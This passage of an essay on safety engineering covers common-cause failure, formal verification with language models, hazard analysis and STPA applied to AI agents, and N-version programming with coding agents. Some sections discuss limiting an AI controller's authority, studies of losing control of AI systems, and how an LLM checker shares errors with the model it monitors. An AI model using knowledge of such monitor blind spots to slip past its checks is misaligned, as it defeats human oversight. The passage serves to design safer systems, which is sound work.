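If engineers can't show that one controller is good enough, they can try to combine two. Suppose that each of two channels (complete controllers, either of which can do the job alone) fails once in 10,000 missions. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on the same mission once in 100 million missions. If a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that stops both, as with the two pumps in the earlier example, the chance that both fail is:

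*0.1 × 1/10,000 + (0.9 × 1/10,000)² ≈ 1/100,000*

The pair fails a thousand times as often as it would if the two channels failed independently. The second term, for separate failures of the two channels, contributes less than a thousandth of the total. A third channel would barely help if the shared cause stopped it too. For the pair to fail in only two of every 100 million missions, the shared cause could account for only about one in 10,000 of each channel's failures, and nobody is likely to see enough failures to check this.

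Hardware engineers can reduce what the channels share by putting them in separate boxes with separate power supplies. For design errors, the usual remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task. The benefit is limited because some situations are harder than others for all the teams. Suppose that one situation in 100 is hard, and that each program fails in 1% of the hard situations and never in the easy ones. Each program then fails once in 10,000 situations. Both fail in the same situation once in a million, which is a hundred times as often as multiplying their failure rates would suggest. The teams in this example shared no code and made no common mistake, but they found the same situations difficult.

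Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't settle whether programs fail independently either. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers who ran the programs for a hundred years would most likely see no joint failure. They might then conclude that the programs fail independently, and estimate that a system of three voting programs would fail about three times in ten billion hours. The real rate would be about 300 times higher. Where programs have failed often enough for researchers to see joint failures, as in John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program, joint failures have been far more common than independence predicts.

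Diversity is still useful. Littlewood and Rushby think the pessimistic reading of this evidence is unfair, and note that by 2012 Airbus flight controls with diverse software had flown an enormous number of hours with apparently no critical failure where the diversity applied. A pair that fails once in 100,000 missions also fails a tenth as often as either channel alone. But engineers can't multiply the two channels' failure rates and use the result to justify leaving something else out.

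The shared cause may be a mistake in the requirements, which separate teams and separate hardware don't protect against. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for managing the fuel pumps, and whichever was rated healthier controlled them. Both had known faults, and the one rated healthier had lost the ability to send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, and they trace both the choice of computer and the ignored alarm to the same mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy.

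### A channel that may be perfect

The best case for assuming that a system will not fail comes from the same paper. Littlewood had worked in the early 1990s on assessing the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system's primary channel ran about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that they were all correct. The secondary channel was hard-wired and much simpler, and either channel could shut down the reactor. An assessor might believe that the simpler channel had no design faults, and Littlewood and Rushby worked out how much this belief should add to confidence in the whole system.

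They call a channel "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs. (They leave aside worn-out hardware, which engineers know how to handle separately.) An assessor can't be certain that a channel is perfect but can put a probability on it. Let *p*ₐ be the chance that the complex channel A fails on a given demand, and *p*ᵦ the chance that the simple channel B is imperfect. The argument then runs as follows:

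1. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so A's failure on a particular demand is no evidence about it.
4. The chance that the pair fails is therefore at most *p*ₐ × *p*ᵦ.

The failure probabilities of two ordinary channels, A and B, can't simply be multiplied, because if A fails, the situation is probably a hard one, in which B is more likely to fail too. But if B is simple enough that it might be perfect, A's probability of failure can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, and people can realistically collect the evidence for both figures. Testing can show that A fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and analysis of B's design might justify 99% confidence that it is perfect. Together these give a bound of one failure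 in 100,000 demands, which would take 300,000 demands without a failure to show by testing alone.

The multiplication leaves out shared causes that could make both channels fail, such as a mistaken safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* for these causes, which makes the bound approximately *C + p*ₐ*p*ᵦ. They suggest one in 100,000 for *C*, based on a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failure.

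| Chance that A fails on a demand | Chance that B is imperfect | Shared causes, *C* | Bound for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | None | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

In the last row, A is ten times less likely to fail and B a hundred times less likely to be imperfect than in the row above, yet the bound only halves, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes. The supply craft from the earlier example has the same problem. If its complex controller makes a dangerous error on one approach in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that its monitor and backup are imperfect, multiplying the two gives a bound of one collision in 100,000 approaches. But if both channels rely on a range sensor that gives a false reading on one approach in 10,000, the bound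 rises to 11 in 100,000, with ten of those due to the sensor.

The 1% figure for B is the chance that the monitor is imperfect, not the share of approaches on which it fails. Any fault in the monitor would be present on every craft in the fleet. If there is one, then on the cautious assumption in step 2, every craft has a collision on one approach in 1,000.

That 1% is a judgement, and Littlewood and Rushby admitted in 2012 that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities and that they had chosen a deliberately cautious value. An assessor may also be unsure of both figures, and for this case Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule from Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident in a figure of one in 10,000 for A, and 90% confident in the same figure for B, can be at least 85% confident in one in 100 million for the pair.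 Whether a 15% doubt is acceptable depends on what the pair protects.

### Machine-checked proofs

The strongest evidence that a program is perfect is a proof. In formal verification, someone writes down precisely what the program must do (the specification), builds a mathematical model of the program and the machine it runs on, and proves that the model meets the specification for every allowed input. Because the proof covers rare inputs too, it doesn't require the long test runs needed to encounter them.

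Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with proofs in 1993. A proof can contain human or tool errors, and it describes a model of the product, which may differ from the actual product. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but wrote that "the set of these problems is now empty".

The first problem has become much smaller because a small program called a proof checker can now verify each step of a proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an excellent job for a language model, because the checker rejects any nonsense and the model has to try again. People who rely on the proof need to trust the checker but not the model.

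Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had previously taken years of expert effort. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this project took a few weeks.

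The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. Claude turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement and proved it for every input under 64 megabytes, far more inputs than any test could try. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found hundreds of bugs the fuzz tests had missed. One of these, in a widely used library for reading XML files, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it.

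These proofs make the set of provable problems sizeable, and they should make it much cheaper to build a simple channel that people have good reason to think is perfect. But they show only that a program starting at any of 239 entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries, will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They also assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and an idealised version of Linux. The libraries may have other bugs, including ones that produce a wrong answer without crashing.

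Some of these conditions are already becoming less restrictive. On 30 October 2026, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the far more common family of processors. Both this proof and Anthropic's are about the compiled program, so they also remove the need to trust the compiler.

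Better tools won't remove the need for a correct specification. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. This is a much stronger result than proving the absence of crashes, and it was possible because a detailed standard existed. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus's employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in this view, but it is hard to disagree with. If a proof about Ariane 5's guidance software had assumed Ariane 4's flight path, it could have been valid but would not have saved the rocket.

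A proof also omits the physical world unless someone models it. A program proven correct can still issue a bad command after radiation flips a bit in its memory, or if the valve it controls is stuck. So a verified program may need an independent limit on its authority, although for a different reason than an unverified one.

### Controllers without a complete specification

It is harder to prove anything about learned controllers, only partly because of the network's size. Engineers often train a network because they can't write down the rule it should follow. For example, nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a docking port. Without one, engineers have no complete specification against which to prove the network correct, however good AI becomes at writing proofs.

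Using AI to write a controller is different from using a neural network as the controller. Kleppmann would prefer AI-generated code with a proof of its correctness to code written by hand. A language model could write an ordinary docking program, which would be as open to proof as any other short program. This seems a better use of AI than letting a network fire the thrusters, at least for the parts of the task that somebody can specify. Long before language models, Johnson and Butler similarly advised in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start.

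For the rest of the task, engineers can prove partial properties. They can prove that a program which caps the network's commands never lets through more than half thrust, whatever the network outputs, and that a run-time assurance monitor never approves a speed above √(2*bd*), the limit at which the supply craft can still stop. For both proofs, they need to know only what the network must not do. The cap or monitor acts as the possibly perfect channel described earlier, and the network is channel A.

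The weak point is the distance *d*. If the craft estimates it with a camera and a second neural network, the proof covers how the monitor uses the estimate but not whether the estimate is right. An error in the estimate makes both the monitor and the controller fail, so it belongs in *C*, the part of the bound that neither channel can reduce. A laser rangefinder used only by the monitor would be a better source, because engineers can specify what it should measure and test it separately from the network.

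## What hazard analyses count as a failure

Engineers will fit a separate rangefinder only if somebody has realised that the first one could be wrong. They look for such errors in a hazard analysis, which is a systematic study of how a system could cause harm and what would prevent it, done before the system is used. Designers then add backups and limits for the failures the analysts list, but usually not for errors the analysts don't count as failures.

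### Severity and probability in civil aviation

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes how makers of airliners can show that their systems are safe enough:

1. List the functions of the aircraft and its systems, such as keeping the cabin pressurised.
2. For each function, work out what would happen if it stopped or went wrong, alone or together with other failures. Each bad outcome is a "failure condition".
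3. Grade the severity of each failure condition.
4. Show that the design makes each one rare enough for its grade.

| Class | Typical effects | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
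| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously or fatally injured | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A single failure must never be enough to cause a catastrophe. Designers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is.

Since the grade depends on the effects, designers can lower it by limiting the system's authority, as Honda did with its cruise speed control. If the same software had controlled the full range of the throttle, it would probably have needed a much more demanding analysis.

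The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and wanted failures of aircraft systems to cause less than a tenth of that. They assumed a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, the same number as in Littlewood and Rushby's fleet example, and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to less than one in a billion per flight hour. An aircraft with a thousand such conditions, each just within the limit, would have a catastrophe about once in a million hours, the rate the regulators started from for severe accidents of all kinds.

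### NASA's rule for crewed spacecraft

NASA also requires a crewed spacecraft to have enough backups to survive at least one failure without a catastrophe. The rules of 2003 and 2005 required it to survive any two, but in 2008 NASA lowered the minimum to one and told projects to use their own safety analysis to decide whether they needed more. Emergency systems such as crew escape don't count as backups under this requirement.

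NASA also limits the probability of losing the crew. NASA's *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024), a guide to designing a spacecraft's computers, networks and sensors, explains why a project needs both this limit and a required number of backups. A designer given only the probability limit could claim that a part was too reliable to need a backup, while one given only the backup requirement could meet it with several unreliable units.

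Like Cassini's rule, this one has explicit exemptions. Primary structure and pressure vessels don't need a backup if engineers follow NASA's approved standards for them.

NASA makes less favorable assumptions about people. It requires the spacecraft to survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator, on board or on the ground, even when another part of the system has already failed.

### A failure table and a fault tree

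Analysts have two standard ways to check whether a design meets such rules. One is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they work upwards from the parts. For each part, they list the ways it can fail, how each failure would affect the rest of the system, and what would contain it.

NASA's guide uses the example of a lander with three laser altimeters. Altimeter 1 might send a wrong height because of a manufacturing defect, wear or radiation. If the flight computers acted on it, they could lose control of the lander and kill the crew. To prevent this, the three computers first make sure they all have the same three readings, then use the middle one. One wrong altimeter can't cause harm, because the middle reading is either correct or lies between two correct ones. But if dust caused the same error in two altimeters, the middle reading would be wrong.

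NASA also asks for an earlier version of this table, made before the hardware is chosen, that lists functions instead of parts. One entry is a malfunction of attitude control (controlling which way the craft points) during docking. Its worst effect, a collision that kills the crew, can happen in less than a minute. Analysts leave out probability at this stage, so nobody can drop an entry because it seems unlikely.

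A fault tree works downwards from the harm. For example, a small water plant might use a program to read a chlorine analyser and set the speed of the pump that adds chlorine to drinking water. If a second analyser shows too much chlorine, the same program sounds an alarm, and an operator then closes a valve to keep the water from reaching customers.

At the top of the tree is "customers get overchlorinated water". Two things must both happen for this: the pump adds too much chlorine, and the protection fails. Suppose that the pump sticks at high speed once in 100 years, and that the first analyser reads too low once in 25 years, which makes the program raise the dose. Suppose also that the second analyser and the valve each fail one time in 100. Either cause of an overdose is enough, and so is either failure of the protection, so the analyst adds the figures within each pair and multiplies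 the results:

*(0.01 + 0.04) × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.001 per year*

This is one accident in 1,000 years, but the tree has no entry for the operator, the program or anything that affects both analysers. The table shows what happens if the analyst adds them one at a time.

| What the tree includes | How often customers get overchlorinated water |
|---|---|
| The four hardware failures | Once in 1,000 years |
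| Also an operator who misses one alarm in ten | Once in about 170 years |
| Also a blocked sample pipe that makes both analysers read low, once in 500 years | Once in about 330 years |
| Also a program error, once in ten years, that misreads both analysers | Once in about 10 years |

The program error has such a large effect because the program controls both the dose and the alarm. If a separate device sounded the alarm, the same error would lower the figure only to once in about 330 years.

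### Where analysts assume that nothing fails

All three omissions have counterparts in official practice. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify the probability of crew error. If a warning is recognisable and the response doesn't overload the crew, the analyst may assume the crew will respond successfully. Boeing relied on prompt action by pilots in this way when it assessed MCAS. The 2024 guidance improves on this by telling manufacturers to check that crews will notice the warning and have time to act, and to consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. But if a crew passes the check, analysts still do the calculation as if it never made a mistake.

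Software usually has no failure rate. The FAA states that errors in requirements, design or programming may cause failures "but are not considered to be failures". NASA's guide likewise deals mainly with physical faults, not design defects. The maker of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine left software errors out of its fault tree.

The FAA requires manufacturers to consider design errors, and to develop and check a program more rigorously the worse its malfunctions could be. This is reasonable because nobody can measure very low software failure rates by testing. But the tree still needs a probability for each branch, and leaving a branch out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. The US military handbook's default of one is a better choice for a first pass. Using it for the water plant would immediately show that one program error can defeat everything except the chance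 that the operator happens to notice.

Analysts may also leave out a branch because they judge it not credible. The FAA allows this only for a failure that "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" would not happen, and it doesn't let manufacturers base that judgement on a probability calculation. NASA's guide avoids the word "credibility" because people easily abuse it. It asks designers who choose not to protect against a type of failure to justify that choice by the failure's consequences or probability. In nearly all cases, it also asks them to keep the failure in their reliability calculations so that managers can see how much risk they are accepting.

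Organizations may accept many known risks. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 components, including some with redundancy, in the categories whose failure could destroy it. It also reports that at any time the Shuttle was flying with more than 3,000 waivers for potential problems that engineers had not fully resolved.

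Another hidden assumption is that every failure requiring a backup to take over will be detected. NASA's guide compares a model in which a single backup computer takes over after every failure of the main computer with one in which it misses some failures. The first model predicts 62% higher reliability over a year than the second. Engineers typically assume that a device's built-in self-tests catch fewer than half of its faults, so the second model is much closer to reality.

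### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

The Shuttle's designers did plan for an error in the main flight software. During launch and re-entry, four of the Shuttle's five identical computers ran the same program, written by IBM. If one of the four broke down, the other three could outvote it, but a bug in the program could have caused errors in all four at once.

The fifth computer therefore ran a different program, written by a separate team at Rockwell. It was smaller and did only what the crew needed to reach orbit or get home. It followed the flight using the Shuttle's sensor data but commanded nothing unless an astronaut pressed a button on the control stick, which would have left the Shuttle flying on that computer alone.

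*Effective Fault Management Guidelines* (Hogan, 2009) suggests that satellite builders worried about design errors take a similar approach and add a second, different design for the same function, even a less capable one. In Hogan's example, a satellite that loses its normal means of determining its orientation falls back on an Earth sensor and a magnetometer.

The Shuttle's backup still shared a lot with the main system, including the type of computer, the sensors and much of the specification. It also relied on an astronaut to recognise a software failure and press the button in time, possibly during a violent launch.

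The backup also caused problems. On 10 April 1981, NASA postponed the Shuttle's first launch by two days because the backup could not synchronise with the other four computers. The cause was a timing error that had roughly a one in 67 chance of appearing each time the computers started up.

No crew had to switch to the backup in 135 missions. By the rule for tests with no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of needing it was below about one in 45 per mission. The backup still seems a sensible precaution for a vehicle carrying up to eight people.

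Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe, partly because it adds complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues prefer to remove the hazard altogether, or to use simple measures such as connectors that fit together only the right way. This is good advice for design errors, but it understates how much redundancy helps with ordinary breakdowns, as when an airliner with two engines loses one and lands on the other.

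### Accidents in which every part works

Even a separately written backup may not help if the accident involves no failure. Leveson, in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, argues that accidents also come from interactions between parts that are all working. She writes that in most accidents involving software, the program did exactly what its specification required. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the ground.

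Her argument depends on a distinction between reliability and safety. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens and closes by testing it on a bench. But whether the valve is safe depends on what flows through it, what is downstream and when it opens, so a very reliable valve can still flood a room when someone commands it to open.

The water plant can have an accident of this kind. One night the town's storage tank fills up, and a second program stops the main pump, as it should. The water in the pipe stands still, and the chlorine at the analyser slowly breaks down. The dosing program gets a low reading and adds more chlorine, as it should. But because the water isn't moving, none of the new chlorine reaches the analyser, so the program keeps adding it. In the morning the main pump starts and pushes a slug of concentrated chlorine towards the town.

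Nothing broke, and both programs met their specifications. An FMEA that listed only broken parts would miss this accident, and the fault tree above has no branch for it. Leveson would say that the plant failed to enforce a safety constraint, a rule about states the system must avoid. Here the constraint is that chlorine must never enter standing water.

### STPA on an AI agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding such constraints. It has four steps:

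1. Name the losses to prevent, such as illness among customers, and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, for example because the controller has a wrong picture of the plant. Also consider how the equipment could fail to carry out a safe command.

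Step 3 of Leveson's method distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action. Suppose one AI agent takes over the dosing pump and another controls the thrusters of the supply craft from the earlier example.

| Unsafe control action | Water plant | Supply craft near a station |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give a command that safety requires | Doesn't start dosing when untreated water is flowing | Doesn't brake |
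| It gives a command that creates a hazard | Adds chlorine to standing water, or far too much to flowing water | Accelerates towards the station at close range |
| It gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | Starts dosing before the main pump runs | Brakes too late to stop |
| It keeps a command going too long or ends it too soon | Keeps up an emergency dose after the need has passed | Stops braking while still moving too fast |

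The entries don't depend on why the agent gives the command. It may have misread a sensor or misunderstood its operator, or an attacker may have taken it over. This is especially useful with AI, because nobody can list all the ways a large neural network might go wrong. Dulac and colleagues make the same point about ships, which carry lifeboats even though nobody can predict every way a ship might sink.

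The water plant's column leads to two limits on the agent's authority. The first is an interlock, a relay that powers the dosing pump only while a switch in the main pipe detects moving water. It prevents the overnight accident and also stops the agent from starting the dose too early. The agent cannot change the interlock, since it is a piece of wiring.

The second is a limit on the dose. The concentration of added chlorine is the dosing rate divided by the flow of water:

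*concentration = dosing rate / flow*

Suppose the pump can add up to 1,000 milligrams of chlorine a second, and the flow varies between 50 and 100 litres a second. The agent could then produce 10 milligrams per litre at full flow and 20 at half flow. The plant normally needs 2, and 3 when the river is dirty. US rules allow a yearly average of up to 4.

A mechanical stop on the pump would be the simplest limit, but it would make the dose too low at full flow when the river is dirty. To keep the concentration at or below 4 milligrams per litre at the lowest flow, the stop would have to hold the pump to 200 milligrams a second, which gives only 2 milligrams per litre at full flow.

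The limit should therefore vary with the flow. A small separate controller could measure the flow and keep the dose between 1 and 4 milligrams per litre, whatever the agent commands. The upper bound is low enough that an emergency dose lasting days should do little harm, so the plant probably doesn't need a timer. The lower bound ensures that flowing water always gets some chlorine.

The agent's judgement still matters despite these limits. If it doses dirty river water at the minimum of 1 milligram per litre, people may still fall ill, so the plant also needs a low-chlorine alarm that doesn't depend on the agent. If the flow meter reads twice the true flow, the small controller will allow 8 milligrams per litre. The interlock should use its own switch, so one bad meter can't defeat both limits.

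On the supply craft, the most dangerous entry in the hazard analysis may be the one where the agent doesn't brake. Limiting the agent's commands can't make it issue a braking command, so the craft needs a backup that can brake on its own, which run-time assurance provides.

### What STPA has shown about AI so far

Industries such as aviation have long used STPA, but its use on AI systems is recent. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used it to study how people could lose control of AI systems. They wrote prompts about how AI could cause problems in each part of a control loop (the controller, its model of the world, the actuators, the sensors and the controlled process). They then applied the prompts to an example in which a national intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats. They cite two other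 2025 demonstrations of STPA on AI systems, one by Simon Mylius and one by Ayvali.

A demonstration like this can show that analysts can apply the method to AI and produce plausible accident scenarios, but not that they have found all the important ones or that another team would find the same ones. Better evidence would come from having several teams analyze the same AI system, some using STPA and some using FMEA, and later comparing their lists with what went wrong.

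Barrett and colleagues say their work covers only a simple control system in operation. It doesn't cover systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or systems in which people and AI share control. It also doesn't try to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the right goals. They regard it as an open question whether the framework would apply to AI more capable than people.

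These limits matter less for the water plant, which has one agent, one pump and a hazard that engineers already understand. STPA is probably most useful in cases like this, where a new AI controls familiar machinery.

### What failure-based methods do well

Barrett and colleagues also accept that the older methods have been particularly successful where engineers can trace an accident to a broken component. Pumps, valves and relays wear out at rates that engineers can estimate from thousands of similar units. A fault tree turns those rates into an estimate for the whole plant and shows whether money would be better spent on a second valve or a better analyser. STPA on its own doesn't produce such numbers, so a designer can't use it to determine whether one backup is enough.

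The older methods are also broader than Leveson's criticism suggests, at least when analysts do them well. NASA's table of functions must cover malfunction as well as loss, and malfunction includes doing the right thing at the wrong time or unprompted. An analyst who considered "the descent engines shut down too early" would have to record the loss of the lander, whether the cause was a broken wire or a bad specification. STPA adds the most when each function looks correct on its own, as with the two programs that poisoned the town's water overnight.

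The FAA has kept the probability figures from the Concorde era because airliners designed with them have been acceptably safe in practice. This is strong evidence for the combination of calculations, backups, engineering judgement and careful software development. It is weaker evidence that the calculations would work without the rest, or for an AI agent that nobody can develop to the same standards.

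The interlock in the water plant shows how the methods fit together. STPA showed that the plant needs it, but the interlock is hardware and can fail. If the flow switch sticks in the "moving" position, nobody will notice, because the plant will run normally until the next time the water stops. The FAA calls this a latent failure. If a latent failure is dangerous, one option the FAA gives manufacturers is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks to no more than one in 1,000.

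Suppose the switch sticks once in 50 years. If plant staff test it yearly, the chance that it has stuck by the time of a test is about one in 50. They would have to test it every 18 days to meet the FAA's figure. They might well skip some of those tests, so a better solution would be a circuit that compares the switch with the flow meter and raises an alarm when the two don't match.

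## Controlled experiments on backups and on AI controllers

An alarm that compares the water plant's flow switch with its flow meter works only if the switch and meter don't fail together and somebody responds when it sounds. Experimenters have tested both kinds of assumption, using programs and people as the backups. More recently they have started testing AI models as backups for one another and as controllers.

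### A second program as backup

In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification. All the programs run at once, and the system follows the majority. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the method's leading advocate, conjectured that teams working separately would rarely make errors that coincide.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption with 27 students, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The program checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given size, and computes 241 true-or-false results. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random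 inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of the 241 results differed.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 126 such cases.

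About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The common faults in Knight and Leveson's first analysis all involved programs from both universities, so distance between the programmers didn't prevent shared faults. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with others.

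Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, and a majority vote of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of about 40.

Avizienis and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years, and around 1990 the authors responded. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, took up four main objections:

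- **The programs were casual student work with too little testing.** They failed less often than the programs in any UCLA experiment that had published failure rates. The students had also done their own testing before the 200 acceptance cases.
- **A later UCLA experiment got a different result.** It found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. But two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and the UCLA team hadn't published an analysis of joint failures.
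- **The problem was too small to allow much diversity.** The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and the one for the missile program to six. But the longer one was long partly because it prescribed algorithms, which leaves programmers less room to differ.
- **A vote fails only if the majority gives the same wrong answer.** Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer when it needs one has failed too. They also recounted the votes one result at a time, as a critic had suggested, and got identical results.

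The reply is convincing on the narrow point that the programs did not fail independently. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. The critics could still be right that professional teams with stricter methods would share fewer faults, but they had no data showing it. Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless or that their figures would apply to other programs.

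### AI programmers repeat the experiment

Asking 27 AI models to write the same program costs much less than hiring 27 programmers, and this has revived interest in the method. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing, running and correcting programs. They had 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases.

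| Results on a million inputs | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected from independent failures | About 126 | About 115 |
| Average failures of one program | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | About 40 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students did, but voting helped them less. It cut their average failures to a third, and much of that reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, not much worse than the average trio's 131.

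One shared mistake seems to explain most of this. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents' programs used the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, a much smaller circle will hold them. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages. Over two thirds of the possible trios of programs never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419, as one would expect if a trio failed whenever two of its members had the same fault.

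Ron and colleagues conclude that voting among AI-written programs is a useful engineering strategy. That seems fair where extra versions cost almost nothing and a threefold improvement is welcome, but it would be a poor reason to leave out a limit on what the software can do. All the programs from OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the acceptance cases then completed the million tests without a failure, so choosing that agent would have worked better than voting, although nobody could have known this in advance. The specification has been public for decades, so it may have been in some of the models' training data.

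*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in a broader test, which used 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models, mostly small or older ones such as GPT-4.1 mini. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24%. Asking a model to be unconventional made almost no difference. The programs were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This makes a backup less useful, because it is most likely to be needed on unusual inputs.

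### One model checking another

Companies often use a second language model to check the first one's output. If the checker agrees, the output goes through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often both models will accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is:

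*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, they would both accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, they both accept about 9.8%. Replacing one model with an equally accurate one from another company might lower the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the overlap to about 8.2%. Halving the share of false claims each model accepts would reduce the overlap more, to about 4.2%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

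Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of measurement it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. (These figures come from classifiers that read the models' internal activity, so they may not match what the models would write.)

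The same paper describes an easy way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An engineer can ask both models whether the tank is more than half full, and separately whether it is half full or less. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models' answers are consistent but wrong.

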